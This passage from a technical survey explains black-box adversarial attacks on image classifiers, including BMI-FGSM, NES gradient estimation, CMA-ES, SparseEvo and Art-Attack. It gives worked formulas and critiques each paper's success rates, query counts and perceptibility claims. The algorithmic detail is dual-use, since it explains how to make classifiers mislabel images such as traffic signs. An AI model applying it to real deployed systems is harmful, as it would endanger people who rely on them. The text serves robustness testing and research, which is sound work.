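All these attacks use a numerical measure as a proxy for human perception. The Delft researchers acknowledge that they did not test their images on people, but argue that altering fewer than 200 pixels is unlikely to hide the object. Their argument does not address whether a person would notice the changes, such as black dots on a pale dog. In *The Generation of Visually Credible Adversarial Examples with Genetic Algorithms*, Bradley and Blossom (2023) make visual credibility the goal of their search and use a survey of human viewers to judge it.

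A person's judgment can also replace the size measure during the search. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), an evolution strategy (CMA-ES) generates a set of pictures and shows them beside the original, with black squares in place of any that the model still labels correctly. The viewer picks the pictures that look closest to the original, and the algorithm uses those choices to update its sampling distribution. Each round therefore tests for success first and size second. In examples with traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures, the viewer chose 5 of 20 pictures in each of three rounds, or about 60 queries in total. The method needs only the model's label, but it would take too much of the viewer's time to test thousands of pictures.

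It is more practical to ask people about the finished pictures, but the result depends on what they are asked. *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) reports a study in which 70 participants labelled adversarial pictures, choosing the correct label for 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures but only 73.6% of the traffic signs. These rates measure whether the object remains recognisable, and a person can recognise a stop sign while still seeing that someone has tampered with the picture.

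Fazlija (2025) used a stricter test: whether viewers can tell that a picture has been altered. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks tested, three that shift colours and three that use diffusion models, failed to produce imperceptible changes. GPT-4o, a model that can examine images, consistently detected the adversarial pictures from only four of the six attacks, so it can serve as a first check but not replace human viewers. The study did not measure how visible the changes made by POBA-GA or the Delft attacks are, but its results are a good reason not to call a perturbation invisible just because its L2 or L0 is low. To support that claim, a tester should mix attacked pictures with untouched ones and ask viewers which are which.

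## Estimating the sign of the gradient with a population

The attacks described so far evolve the perturbation itself. A population can also evolve a direction, which specifies only whether to raise or lower each entry of the picture. The attack takes a small step in that direction and then searches again from the new picture. BMI-FGSM, which did badly in the Delft comparison, works this way to imitate a fast white-box attack without using the gradient.

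### The white-box step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every entry of a picture by the same amount:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function turns positive numbers into +1 and negative numbers into −1. For a gradient of (0.80, −0.02, 0.10) and an ε of 0.05, the perturbation is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). The method moves the second entry the full distance even though it hardly affects the loss, because an L∞ limit applies to each entry separately, and moving one entry less would not allow another to move more. If the loss were linear near the picture, it would rise by 0.05 × (0.80 + 0.02 + 0.10) = 0.046, the largest increase possible within the limit.

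Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the picture moves. *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method (M-DI2-FGSM)* (2018) sets out two refinements. The iterative version takes T small steps, recomputes the gradient before each and clips the result to the limit:

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + β · sign(∇L(x_t))), usually with β = ε/T

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, uses the sign of a running total instead of the latest gradient:

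g_{t+1} = μ g_t + ∇L(x_t)/‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the total, and μ sets how much of the old total remains. With μ = 1, an entry whose scaled gradient is 0.003 at one step and −0.001 at the next keeps moving upward, because the total is still positive.

### Searching for the signs

A black-box tester cannot compute ∇L but needs only its signs, and not all of them. In the example above, getting the second sign wrong would still give 96% of the largest possible rise in the loss. In general, if the entries with correct signs make up a share w of the gradient's total absolute value, a linear loss rises by 2w − 1 times the maximum rise. A random sign pattern has w close to one half, so it barely changes the loss. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 equally important entries, it would typically raise or lower the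 loss by about 0.26% of the maximum.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, a different group from the one behind the adaptive few-pixel attack, search for a better pattern with differential evolution. Their attack, BMI-FGSM, is score-based and works as follows:

1. Make N patterns, each with a random +1 or −1 in every entry.
2. Add α times each pattern to the current picture and query the classifier. In an untargeted attack, the score is the probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. In a targeted attack, it is the probability of the target's strongest rival minus that of the target. Lower is better in both.
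3. For G generations, make one child per pattern, score it in the same way, and keep the better of child and parent.
4. Add β times each surviving pattern to the current picture, query the results, and make the best one the new current picture.
5. Keep the best fifth of the patterns, replace the others with random ones, reduce α by β, and return to the second step. Stop when the current picture fools the model or after T rounds.

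### What the mutation rule can change

The standard differential evolution formula would turn entries of +1 and −1 into values such as 3, so Lin and colleagues apply the sign function to the result:

v = sign(x₁ + DR(x₂ − x₃))

DR is the factor that other papers call F. In each entry, x₂ − x₃ is −2, 0 or 2. If x₁ is +1, the smallest possible sum is 1 − 2DR, which is negative only when DR exceeds 0.5. The same holds with the signs reversed when x₁ is −1. The following example has five entries:

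| | Entries |
|---|---|
| x₁ | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| x₂ | +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| x₃ | −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| v with DR = 0.4 | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| v with DR = 0.5 | +1, 0, −1, 0, +1 |
| v with DR = 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1, +1 |

When DR is below 0.5, the formula returns x₁. At exactly 0.5, some sums are zero, and because the usual sign function maps zero to zero, the step leaves those entries of the image unchanged. All values above 0.5 have the same effect, at least while all entries are +1 or −1, so the only choice that matters is whether DR is below, at or above 0.5.

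Lin and colleagues used a DR of 1, so their mutation works. But copying F = 0.5 from the one-pixel attack, or the F = 0.1 that gave the faintest changes in the five-pixel study, would damage the search or disable its mutation.

With DR at 1, v copies x₂ where x₂ differs from both x₁ and x₃, and copies x₁ everywhere else. In a random population, v therefore differs from x₁ in about a quarter of the entries. Every sign in v comes from an existing pattern, so once all the patterns agree on an entry, mutation cannot change it, even if the sign is wrong.

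Crossover then takes each entry from v with probability 0.9 and otherwise from the parent. In a random population, the child differs from its parent in about 45% of entries, or roughly 1,380 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. In early generations, the algorithm therefore compares largely unrelated patterns, and the changes become smaller only as the patterns become more similar.

### Two step sizes and candidate reuse

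BMI-FGSM tests a pattern over a longer distance than it moves the picture, which Lin and colleagues call double step size. With a limit of 0.2 and 20 rounds, the permanent step β stays at 0.01, while the trial distance α starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.01 per round. The distance already travelled and the trial distance add up to 0.2, so no trial picture exceeds the limit.

Lin and colleagues say they use the longer trial distance because very short trials can trap the search in a local optimum. Longer trials may also help because a very confident network's probabilities barely change over a short distance, so rounding can give different patterns the same score. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

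Any trial picture that fools the model is already a valid adversarial picture, because the trial pictures stay within the limit. The published algorithm doesn't return it, and continues until the picture built from the permanent steps succeeds. This gives smaller perturbations but uses more queries. A tester who only wants to know whether an attack succeeds within the limit should check the trial pictures too.

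Candidate reuse replaces momentum by keeping the best fifth of the patterns from one step to the next. The gradient usually changes little over a short step, so a pattern that was useful before the step is probably still useful after it. Random patterns fill the remaining places and restore any signs that the population had lost.

Lin and colleagues removed these features one at a time in untargeted attacks on VGG16, an ImageNet network:

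| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full BMI-FGSM | 98.6% |
| One step size | 70.3% |
| No candidate reuse | 0% |
| Perturbed pictures in the population instead of signs | 63.5% |

Without reuse, the network's confidence in the correct class was still near 0.99 after a total of 2,000 generations. Each round has too few generations to find a useful direction from scratch, so BMI-FGSM depends on one search that continues across rounds. The last row is evidence for evolving signs, but Lin and colleagues kept all other settings the same, and those settings may have suited signs better.

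### Success, size and time

Lin and colleagues chose 100 pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten per class, and attacked each picture once without a target and once toward each of the nine other classes. For ImageNet, they chose 100 pictures and ran one untargeted and one targeted attack on each. They ignored pictures that the network misclassified. This seems to have removed about a quarter of the ImageNet pictures, since the ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 1/74. An untargeted ImageNet attack counted as a success only if the correct class left the network's top five predictions, which is stricter than the usual rule.

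The population was 100 throughout. BMI-FGSM had an L∞ limit of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. MI-FGSM's limit was also 0.4 on MNIST but only 0.05 on CIFAR-10. ZOO, the other black-box attack, minimises L2, so the table gives no L∞ size for it.

| Pictures and attack | Success, untargeted / targeted | Average size, untargeted / targeted | Average time, untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MI-FGSM | 100% / 100% | 0.195 / 0.247 | 0.1 s / 0.2 s |
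| MNIST, ZOO | 100% / 97.8% | – | 68.4 s / 87.4 s |
| MNIST, BMI-FGSM | 100% / 98.2% | 0.227 / 0.314 | 16.7 s / 23.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 100% / 100% | 0.020 / 0.035 | both under 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 100% / 94.8% | – | 143.9 s / 189.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, BMI-FGSM | 100% / 96.3% | 0.034 / 0.047 | 20.6 s / 30.4 s |
| ImageNet, MI-FGSM | 98.6% / 98.6% | 0.003 / 0.005 | under 0.1 min / 0.1 min |
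| ImageNet, ZOO | 98.6% / 21.6% | – | 18.1 min / 230.9 min |
| ImageNet, BMI-FGSM | 98.6% / 93.2% | 0.025 / 0.046 | 7.4 min / 19.5 min |

BMI-FGSM nearly matched the success rates of the white-box attack, MI-FGSM, but its perturbations were larger. They were 16% larger for untargeted attacks on MNIST, 70% larger on CIFAR-10, and more than eight times as large on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues describe the sizes on the two smaller datasets as very close to MI-FGSM's, which is fair for untargeted attacks on MNIST but not for CIFAR-10.

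The ImageNet perturbation sizes also give a rough idea of how good the evolved patterns were. If the loss were linear, a perturbation about eight times as large would mean that the patterns had about 12% of the largest possible effect per unit of size, and so had the right signs for about 56% of the gradient's total weight. The patterns fooled the network on 73 of 74 pictures, even though 56% seems little better than guessing.

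The 96.3% targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 may depend on the looser limit. The perturbations averaged 0.047 in size, so many were probably larger than 0.05, and the success rate under MI-FGSM's limit would then be lower.

BMI-FGSM was faster than ZOO in every row. The gap was largest for targeted ImageNet attacks, where ZOO took nearly 12 times as long and usually failed. But BMI-FGSM stopped at its first success, while ZOO kept running to reduce the L2 size. Lin and colleagues mention GenAttack and the evolution strategy of Ilyas and colleagues, both described below, but do not compare BMI-FGSM with either.

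### The missing query counts

Lin and colleagues give running times but no query counts for these experiments. Their settings allow up to about 200,000 queries per image on each of the two smaller datasets, with 100 patterns, 50 generations and 40 rounds on MNIST, and 100 patterns, 100 generations and 20 rounds on CIFAR-10.

The attack used fewer queries in practice because it stopped early. With steps of 0.01, the average untargeted perturbation size of 0.034 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to three or four rounds, or roughly 34,000 queries. On MNIST, 0.227 corresponds to about 23 rounds, or 114,000 queries. These round and query counts are estimates from the published settings.

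Lin and colleagues report that the first success on ImageNet came at iteration 861 on average. "Iteration" must mean generation here, because there are only a few dozen rounds at most. With 100 patterns, that is about 86,000 queries. GenAttack needed a median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet for targeted attacks, which are usually harder than untargeted ones, although the networks and success criteria differ.

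Lin and colleagues adapted the CIFAR-10 settings for the ImageNet runs, and the ImageNet figures don't fit the original settings. Under those settings, the attack would be in its ninth round after 861 generations, and nine steps of 0.01 would give a perturbation size of 0.09 instead of 0.025. The ImageNet runs must have used shorter steps or more generations per round, so testers should not expect the same result with the CIFAR-10 settings.

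The Delft comparison allowed 8,000 queries in total, which by these estimates is too few for one round at the CIFAR-10 settings. However, Lin and colleagues allowed only 5,000 queries when they attacked Aliyun, a commercial service.

### Transfer to other models

Lin and colleagues also showed the successful pictures to other networks. The table gives the share of untargeted adversarial pictures that made the second network err:

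| Second network | MI-FGSM | ZOO | BMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 30.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all-convolutional network | 26.8% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 19.4% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 31.6% | 10.6% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 11.0% | 37.0% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 12.3% | 37.0% | 30.1% |

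Lin and colleagues write that BMI-FGSM's ImageNet pictures transfer better than ZOO's, but the untargeted results show the opposite. BMI-FGSM's targeted transfer rates are higher (29.0% and 33.3%, against 25.0% and 31.3%), but ZOO's seem to come from only 16 successful pictures. BMI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM on ImageNet may be due to its much larger perturbations. Lin and colleagues also do not mention removing pictures that the second network already misclassified, so part of every transfer rate may come from ordinary errors.

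### Averaging random directions

BMI-FGSM takes a few steps and searches at length before each one. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) instead takes many steps, each based on a rough estimate of the gradient. It uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to make each estimate with relatively few queries.

NES replaces P(x), the probability of the target class on picture x, with its average over a cloud of similar pictures. Each of these is x + σu, where u is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of this average is

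∇E[P(x + σu)] = (1/σ) E[P(x + σu) u]

The right-hand side contains no derivative of P. The derivation, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, write out step by step, differentiates the Gaussian density instead of the network, and the tester knows that density exactly. To estimate the expectation from queries, Ilyas and colleagues try each random direction both forwards and backwards:

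ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] u_i

Each of the n pairs takes two queries. The attack then moves the picture by a fixed amount along the sign of ĝ, as the iterative white-box method does, with momentum and clipping.

Suppose a picture has only two entries and the probability of the target class near it is 0.20 + 3δ₁ − δ₂, so the true gradient is (3, −1). With σ = 0.01, two pairs might give:

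| Direction u | P(x + σu) | P(x − σu) | Difference times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.225 | 0.175 | (0.0500, 0.0250) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.176 | 0.224 | (0.0192, −0.0576) |

The last column sums to (0.0692, −0.0326). Dividing by 2nσ = 0.04 gives an estimate of (1.73, −0.82). This is too small but has the right signs, so the attack raises the first entry and lowers the second. The first pair alone would have given (2.50, 1.25), whose second sign is wrong.

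Pairing each forward query with a backward one cancels the constant 0.20. Using only the forward queries and dividing by nσ would give (7.7, 16.2), because the constant would then multiply every direction and outweigh the differences.

Ilyas and colleagues subtract the sign of the estimated gradient, which is right for the gradient of a loss, but their pseudo-code estimates the gradient of a class probability. If that class is the target, subtracting would make the target less likely, so an implementer should check the direction of the step.

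Estimating each partial derivative separately for an Inception-v3 input image would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a population of 50 per step. If that means 25 pairs, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. They derive a bound showing that an estimate from enough random directions preserves the gradient's length, but the attack uses only the signs, and the bound doesn't guarantee that those are correct.

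The attack still works, because small gains add up over many steps while the errors partly cancel. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures in targeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to a million queries. The median was 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each, which is within 5% of GenAttack's median on the same network with the same limit.

Du and colleagues use the same estimator with momentum and need only 1,701 queries on average to reach a chosen ImageNet class. But they start from a plain grey picture and set no limit on how much it can change, so the result is weak evidence about small perturbations.

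### Learning the shape of the sampling distribution

NES always samples from a round cloud of fixed width. CMA-ES also learns how wide the cloud should be and in which directions to stretch it. It draws each candidate, as Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out, from

x_k = m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the centre, σ is the overall step size and C is the covariance matrix, which sets the cloud's shape. The new centre is a weighted average of the best candidates, usually the better half, with the largest weight on the best. The weights depend only on rank, so replacing probabilities with their logarithms would change nothing. That avoids the trouble that Huawei's version of GenAttack has with very small probabilities.

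Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores. If CMA-ES had drawn the four pictures in the example above, the best two would have scored 0.225 and 0.224. The usual logarithmic weights for four candidates would give them about 80% and 20%, although their scores are almost equal. The centre would move by (0.0088, 0.0017), which raises the second entry when it should fall. NES gets both signs right from the same four queries because it uses the size of each difference. A larger population makes such errors less likely.

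To update the shape, CMA-ES writes each selected step as y_i = (x_i − m)/σ, with m the old centre, and calculates

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ + c₁ p pᵀ

Each off-diagonal entry of y_i y_iᵀ is positive if the two corresponding pixels moved in the same direction and negative if they moved in opposite directions. If successful candidates repeatedly raise two neighbouring pixels together, the covariance between those pixels becomes positive, and later candidates tend to change them together. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the cloud of candidates is three times as wide in the direction where both pixels rise or fall equally as in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. The path p accumulates the centre's recent moves, and the constants c₁ and c_μ set how fast the cloud's shape changes.

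A second path controls the step size σ, which grows if recent moves point the same way and shrinks if they cancel out. Hansen describes the aim as matching the cloud to the contours of the function. On a simple bowl-shaped function, the ideal cloud is long in directions where the function is flat and short in directions where it is steep.

Because the full matrix is impractical for large images, attacks often keep only its diagonal. *A cma-es-based adversarial attack on black-box deep neural networks* (2019) does this by fitting independent Gaussians, and reports 30% fewer queries than the best earlier black-box attack on ImageNet classifiers. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, also use a diagonal matrix in a label-only attack. A diagonal matrix gives each entry its own step size but leaves out links between entries, so the cloud in the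 two-pixel example would be round again. A report that an attack "uses CMA-ES" on ImageNet should therefore specify the version.

Evolution strategies can search for signs as well. In one of its two formulations, *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* keeps two numbers, a_i and b_i, for each entry or tile, and gives it the sign +1 with probability

e^{a_i}/(e^{a_i} + e^{b_i})

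If the two numbers are equal, each sign has a 50% chance, and if a_i is larger by 1, its sign has a 73% chance. The strategy can then evolve continuous numbers, while each entry moves by the full limit in every image it queries, apart from any clipping to the legal pixel range. The chance of a sign reaches 100% only when the gap between the two numbers is infinite, so the study favours strategies that can increase their step size quickly or occasionally take very large steps.

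## Evolving masks, shapes and generated images instead of pixel values

Even an attack that searches only for signs has to choose one for every entry, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 entries. An attack can avoid this by evolving a shorter description of the perturbation, called an encoding, and calculating the pixel values from it. The five numbers of the one-pixel attack are an encoding, and so is GenAttack's small grid of noise. A shorter encoding leaves fewer numbers to find, but the search can only produce perturbations that the encoding can represent, so it may fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

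The encoding also has to suit the way the algorithm makes new candidates. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) points out that differential evolution can exceed a limit on the number of changed pixels if each candidate stores a change for every pixel in the image. Adding the scaled difference of two candidates to a third could alter every pixel that any of the three alters, so three candidates with ten changed pixels each could produce a child with 30. A fixed-length list of pixel positions avoids this problem.

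### Taking pixels from a second picture

*An Evolutionary-Based Black-Box Attack to Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2021) builds an adversarial picture from two existing ones. Most of its pixels come from the picture under attack and a small number from a target picture. According to the abstract, the attack combines an evolutionary method with bisection, greatly reduces the perturbation's L0 size while limiting its L2 size, and does better on large pictures. The abstract gives no success rates or query counts, and doesn't state whether the search needs the classifier's probabilities or only its labels.

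A similar attack, SparseEvo, needs only labels. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, describe its targeted version as follows:

1. Choose a starting picture that the model already gives the target label. Make a mask with one bit per pixel, set to 1 wherever the two pictures differ. A 1 takes the pixel from the starting picture and a 0 takes it from the source.
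2. Create each member of the population by switching off a fixed share of the 1s at random. Keep it only if the model still gives the target label.
3. In each round, combine the best mask with two others drawn at random, then switch off a small random share of the 1s in the result.
4. Query the model. The child's fitness is its L2 distance from the source if it has the target label, and infinite if it does not. Lower is better.
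5. Replace the worst mask in the population if the child is fitter.

An ImageNet mask has 50,176 bits, 24 times fewer than the roughly 1.2 million in a full-size picture with 8 bits per colour value. However, the mask allows only two possible colours for each pixel, so it cannot represent a change that needs a third. The result therefore depends on the starting picture, and a tester who gets a poor result should try several.

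The encoding also works when the attacker can see only the predicted label. A mask of all 1s reproduces the starting picture, which has the target label, so the search begins with a successful attack and only has to reduce the change to the original image. But early in the search, the result may consist mostly of the starting picture, and a person might give it the target label too. A success rate for this kind of attack is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of changed pixels.

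Vo and colleagues want to minimise the number of changed pixels, but their fitness function uses L2 distance, which can rank masks differently. Suppose the source has four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and the starting picture has (0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4). The mask 1100 changes two pixels and gives an L2 distance of 0.51. The mask 0010 changes only one but gives an L2 distance of 0.80, so if both masks succeed, the search ranks the first higher. A tester who reports L0 should record the successful mask with the fewest changed pixels as well as the fittest one.

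In one example, changing 78 pixels, or 0.16% of the picture, turned a traffic light into a street sign for an ImageNet model. Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs significantly fewer queries than Pointwise, a label-only attack that greedily restores pixels to their original values. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on attacking models that label every pixel of a picture, still lists SparseEvo among the representative label-only attacks that change few pixels.

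Masks work less well for a patch, a block of adjoining pixels. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) rejects SparseEvo's encoding, arguing that it cannot define contiguous regions, and applies differential evolution to whole numbers instead. A mask can in fact contain a solid rectangle of 1s, but random flips soon put holes in it. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) also uses different encodings for scattered and adjoining pixels.

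### Overlapping transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) borrows a technique from evolutionary art, in which a program imitates a picture by layering coloured shapes. This targeted, score-based attack layers the shapes on the image it is trying to get misclassified. A circle needs seven numbers: two for the centre, one for the radius, three for the colour and one for the transparency. A rectangle needs eight and a triangle ten. One hundred circles therefore need 700 numbers, compared with the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image.

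After placing all the shapes, the attack clips the result to an L∞ limit of 0.05. This removes much of the information in a shape's colour. If a half-transparent circle with a value of 0.90 covers a pixel at 0.50, the pixel rises to 0.70 and clipping brings it back to 0.55. A circle with a value of 0.70 would give the same result. The outcome often depends only on whether the shape is lighter or darker than the picture in each colour channel, so the attack resembles a search over whether to raise or lower each channel in each patch.

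The pseudo-code layers the shape onto the picture by adding their colour values. Because these values lie between 0 and 1, addition could only brighten pixels. The text describes the shapes as transparent, so an implementation should probably blend the two colours as in the example.

The attack keeps one set of shapes at a time. In each generation, it copies the set, changes some of the numbers that define one randomly chosen shape, and scores the copy with one query. It keeps the copy if the score is better. Occasionally it also changes the order in which the shapes overlap. The changed numbers either shift by up to 0.5 or take completely new values. After k failures in a row, the probability of completely new values is 0.75 × k/10. The formula as printed exceeds 1 from the 14th failure, so the search then stops making small adjustments until it next improves.

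Williams and Li took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They attacked the three network designs from the one-pixel study, with up to 10,000 queries per attack. The table gives the range across the three networks, and its query averages include only successful attacks.

| Shapes | Numbers to evolve | Targeted success rate | Average queries |
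|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54.4–58.6% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94.3–99.0% | 893–1,089 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73.0–80.9% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90.0–95.8% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 74.6–82.7% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89.4–95.8% | 1,199–1,556 |

Adding shapes made the encoding longer but raised the success rate, which then levelled off. With too many triangles or rectangles, the rate fell again, which Williams and Li attribute to the larger search space. Using more circles raised the success rate and lowered the number of queries.

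They suggest that circles did best because they produce sparser noise in local patches, which exploits a weakness of the networks. But the test does not separate shape from size, because only the circles had a size limit, a radius of at most 5.3 pixels. A random circle covers about 3% of a CIFAR-10 picture on average, and a random rectangle about 11%. Five circles therefore leave most of the picture untouched, which probably explains why they did worst. One hundred random circles cover nearly all of it, so their noise is made of small patches but is not sparse. Limiting the triangles and rectangles to the same size would show whether shape matters.

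Williams and Li also report that Art-Attack, even with its worst settings, beat GenAttack and the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues on all three networks. This implies that GenAttack succeeded in under 59% of attacks. In its own paper, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the same L∞ limit and a median of 804 queries, so the 10,000-query budget is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may exist because Williams and Li made both rival attacks evolve their noise on an 8 by 8 grid, while the original GenAttack test on CIFAR-10 used the full-size picture. The networks also differed. Art-Attack with 100 circles is a strong attack, but it has not been shown to beat a well-configured GenAttack.

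The same experiment is also an independent check on the one-pixel attack. The attack's targeted success rate was 4.1% to 9.6%, much closer to the rates Su and colleagues found on the original CIFAR-10 test set than to their higher rates on the Kaggle pictures.

### Searching only where the classifier looks

An attack can also search over ordinary pixel values but limit how many pixels it may change. *PISA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) searches only the salient region, the part of the picture that matters most to the label, and uses only one of every two neighbouring pixels there. *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), apparently an earlier version of the same attack, describes the steps.

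The attack finds the salient region with class activation mapping, which shows how much each area of a picture contributed to the label. This requires access to a network's internals, so Wang and colleagues apply it to a small proxy network, SqueezeNet, instead of the target. The attack can change only pixels with a non-zero value on the map, and a checkerboard pattern excludes half of those, since neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information. If the map covered 40% of a 224 by 224 picture, about 30,000 of the 150,528 colour values would be left.

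PICA evolves these values with NSGA-II, which keeps a Pareto front of trade-offs between the probability of the correct class and the L2 size of the change. It uses a population of 50 and up to 10,000 queries, and returns the smallest change that fools the model. On 100 ImageNet images, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 85% to 0% and that of Inception-v3 from 83% to 2%. An earlier multi-objective attack that changes the image in blocks reduced accuracy to 7% on ResNet-101 and 18% on Inception-v3.

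Neither attack limited the size of its changes, so the accuracies don't show which was better. Wang and colleagues claim that PICA's changes are harder to see, but they support this with example pictures rather than average sizes. They tested the map's contribution on one randomly chosen picture, and the checkerboard's also on one picture. Both steps could plausibly help a search with 10,000 queries, but two pictures are too few to show how much.

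*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a related attack from the same group that uses the map without the checkerboard. It stores each change as an on/off bit multiplied by an amount, so the search can switch a change off without losing the amount. During the run, the optimiser also trains two small neural networks on the best candidates and uses them to compress candidates before crossover and mutation.

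This attack reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0% on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 queries per picture. Its perturbations had an average L2 size of 3.96 on ResNet-101 and 4.06 on Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues write that it made smaller perturbations than the five attacks they compared it with, but in their table three of the five had smaller averages on ResNet-101 and four did on Inception-v3. One of those is the label-only Boundary Attack, which averaged 0.036 and 0.19, although it used 125,000 queries and failed far more often. The evidence for the map is again a single picture, on which the guided search produced visibly less noise.

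All of these attacks miss any successful change outside the region that the proxy marks. Wang and colleagues report that the choice of proxy made little difference, which eases this concern for ordinary networks trained on the same data. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a proxy's gradients to rank the pixels, then changes them one at a time, guided by the target's outputs. It needs no population and reports success rates comparable to those of white-box attacks.

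### Evolving the input of an image generator

A generative network can encode a whole picture in 100 numbers or fewer. In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a second network is trained against it to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After training, the generator can make new pictures from new lists. Each list is called a latent vector, and the set of possible lists is the latent space.

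Nesmachnow and Toutouh evolve the latent vector, which has 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. Their generators also take a class as input, so the search can set the class to 3 and look for a vector that produces an image the classifier doesn't classify as a 3. A genetic algorithm chooses parents by tournaments of three, crosses them at two points and adds Gaussian noise. They run it 30 times per class, for 400 generations each time, with a population of 50 for digits and 100 for objects.

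They tried two fitness functions, both of which the search maximises. The first is one minus the highest class probability, so it rewards hesitation of any kind. The second is

f = 2 − |p₁ − p₂| − p_k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p_k is the probability of the requested class. Neither requires a wrong label. If the classifier gives the requested class 0.51 and another class 0.49, the label is correct and f is 1.47. If it gives the requested class 0.01 and another 0.99, the label is confidently wrong, yet f is only 1.01. Ranking every success above every failure, the remedy suggested for POBA-GA, would avoid this.

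The second function still found more errors:

| Pictures | Share misclassified, first function | Share misclassified, second function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 58% | 75% |

The reported success rates of up to 35% and 75% are shares of all the pictures that the searches generated, including those from early generations, so they differ from an attack success rate. A population that has settled around one good vector produces many similar pictures, and each counts separately. The share of runs that found at least one error would be closer to the usual measure, and it could be much higher, since the searches found errors for every class. The error counts under the second function range from 1,698 for the digit 9 to 108,399 for the digit 3. The rates are useful for comparing searches in the same set-up. With the same number of evaluations, the genetic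 algorithm found 523,273 misclassified digits and a local search with restarts found 410,017.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh also conclude from these rates that object classifiers are more vulnerable than digit classifiers. But the two tests used different generators, so the difference may come partly from how reliably each generator produces images of the requested class.

### Whether a generated picture is a perturbation

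A newly generated picture, like the evolved pictures of Nguyen and colleagues, has no original, so it is not an adversarial perturbation. Researchers call such pictures unrestricted adversarial examples. They can reveal errors that small changes to photographs would miss, but they do not show how well a classifier withstands small changes to a given photograph, so their success rates belong in a separate table.

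The true label is also less certain for a generated image. A photograph's label comes from its dataset and presumably still applies after a small perturbation, whereas a generated image is labelled with the class requested from the generator. If the generator is asked for a 9 but produces an image that looks like a 7, and the classifier outputs 7, the search records a success even though that output is reasonable. Evolution can make this problem worse because it favours any vector whose image is classified differently from the requested class, including vectors for which the generator has failed.

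Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated pictures correctly, but they don't describe testing this with people. The second fitness function alone produced 2,990,348 misclassified pictures of objects, which would take one person 35 days to view nonstop at one second each. The claim may hold for the printed examples, but the rates of 35% and 75% depend on it holding for the rest.

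Kotyan, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Free*, address the problem by limiting the search. They cite earlier work in which searching the whole latent space mostly found pictures that no longer matched the requested class. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which turns a random vector into a picture by gradually removing noise. It starts from a vector whose picture the classifier labels correctly, and uses CMA-ES to change each number in the vector by no more than a fixed amount. Loosening this limit raised the success rate.

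This restores a reference picture, but the limit applies to the generator's input, where a small change can alter the picture considerably. Some of the published examples differ visibly from their starting pictures. Kotyan and colleagues also use automatic image-quality scores, which can show that a picture looks realistic but not that it contains the right object.
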